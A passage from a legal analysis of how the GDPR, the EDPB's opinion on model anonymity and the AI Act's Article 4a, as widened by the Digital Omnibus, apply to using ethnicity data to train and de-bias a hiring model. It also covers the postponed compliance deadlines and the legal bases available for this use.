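This test is hard to apply to a fairness-trained model. Suppose an attack on the hiring model identifies ethnicity 90% of the time for people in its training data, but only 70% of the time for similar people who were not in it. The model would then be hard to call anonymous. If the attack scores 70% for both groups, it may have learned only a general pattern that links CVs to ethnicity. The Board says that inaccurate, statistically inferred information can be personal data, but it sets no baseline for separating these two cases. A probe that can decode the ethnicity of new applicants therefore doesn't settle whether the weights are personal data.

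If a model isn't anonymous, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to the training records. The provider then needs a legal basis for keeping and using it, and can't store it indefinitely without a reason. If the weights reveal training subjects' ethnicity, a regulator could also argue that deleting the ethnicity column didn't fully meet Article 4a's deletion requirement. The Opinion doesn't resolve this, because the Board left special categories of data out of its analysis.

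If a company unlawfully used ethnicity data to train a model but then made the model truly anonymous, the Board considers that the violation shouldn't affect the model's later use. If the model still contains personal data, regulators decide case by case whether the violation affects later use, and an employer that buys the model is expected to check whether the developer used the data lawfully.

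A company that claims its model is anonymous should have documents to support the claim, ideally showing who tested the model, how, and with what results. If a regulator can't confirm the claim from these documents, it may find that the company has violated its duty to demonstrate compliance. A fairness auditor should ask for the same documents, since an attribute-inference test from 2028, when the provider still had the ethnicity data, may be the only remaining evidence of what could be inferred from the model at that time.

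### The rules in late 2026

The Digital Omnibus widened the permission. Article 10(5) covered only providers of high-risk systems, while Article 4a also covers companies that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. Van Bekkum described a Dutch dating app, Breeze, that a human rights body told to correct its algorithm. Dating apps aren't high-risk, so the original exception would not have helped Breeze, but the new one could.

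Mondaq reports that the privacy regulators raised concerns in January 2026 about the wider use of sensitive data. The final text applies the strict-necessity test and all six conditions to the new users as well.

The wording for these users is broader in one respect, since it refers to biases that could cause discrimination and does not tie them to datasets as Article 10(2) does. The employer in the example may therefore have a clearer right to test the finished model for bias than the company that built it.

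The permission already applies, but the duty to examine datasets for bias has been postponed to December 2, 2027 for hiring, credit and most other high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay makes it harder to establish a legal basis for correcting bias now, because the GDPR requires a general ground for using personal data as well as an exception for special categories. Van Bekkum considered a legal obligation the most plausible ground, but a provider of a hiring model has no such obligation under the AI Act until December 2027. The provider may have to rely on its "legitimate interest" instead, which gives people a right to object to the use of their data. If many do, the remaining data may no longer be representative.

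A separate Digital Omnibus proposal would amend the GDPR itself. On July 1, 2026, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that the proposal still had to go through the legislative process.

The later start date also lets some older models avoid the Act's high-risk rules. These rules will cover a system already on the market in December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company can therefore use ethnicity data to train a hiring model in 2026, delete the data as Article 4a requires, and sell the unchanged model to private employers for years without having to produce the Act's technical documentation.
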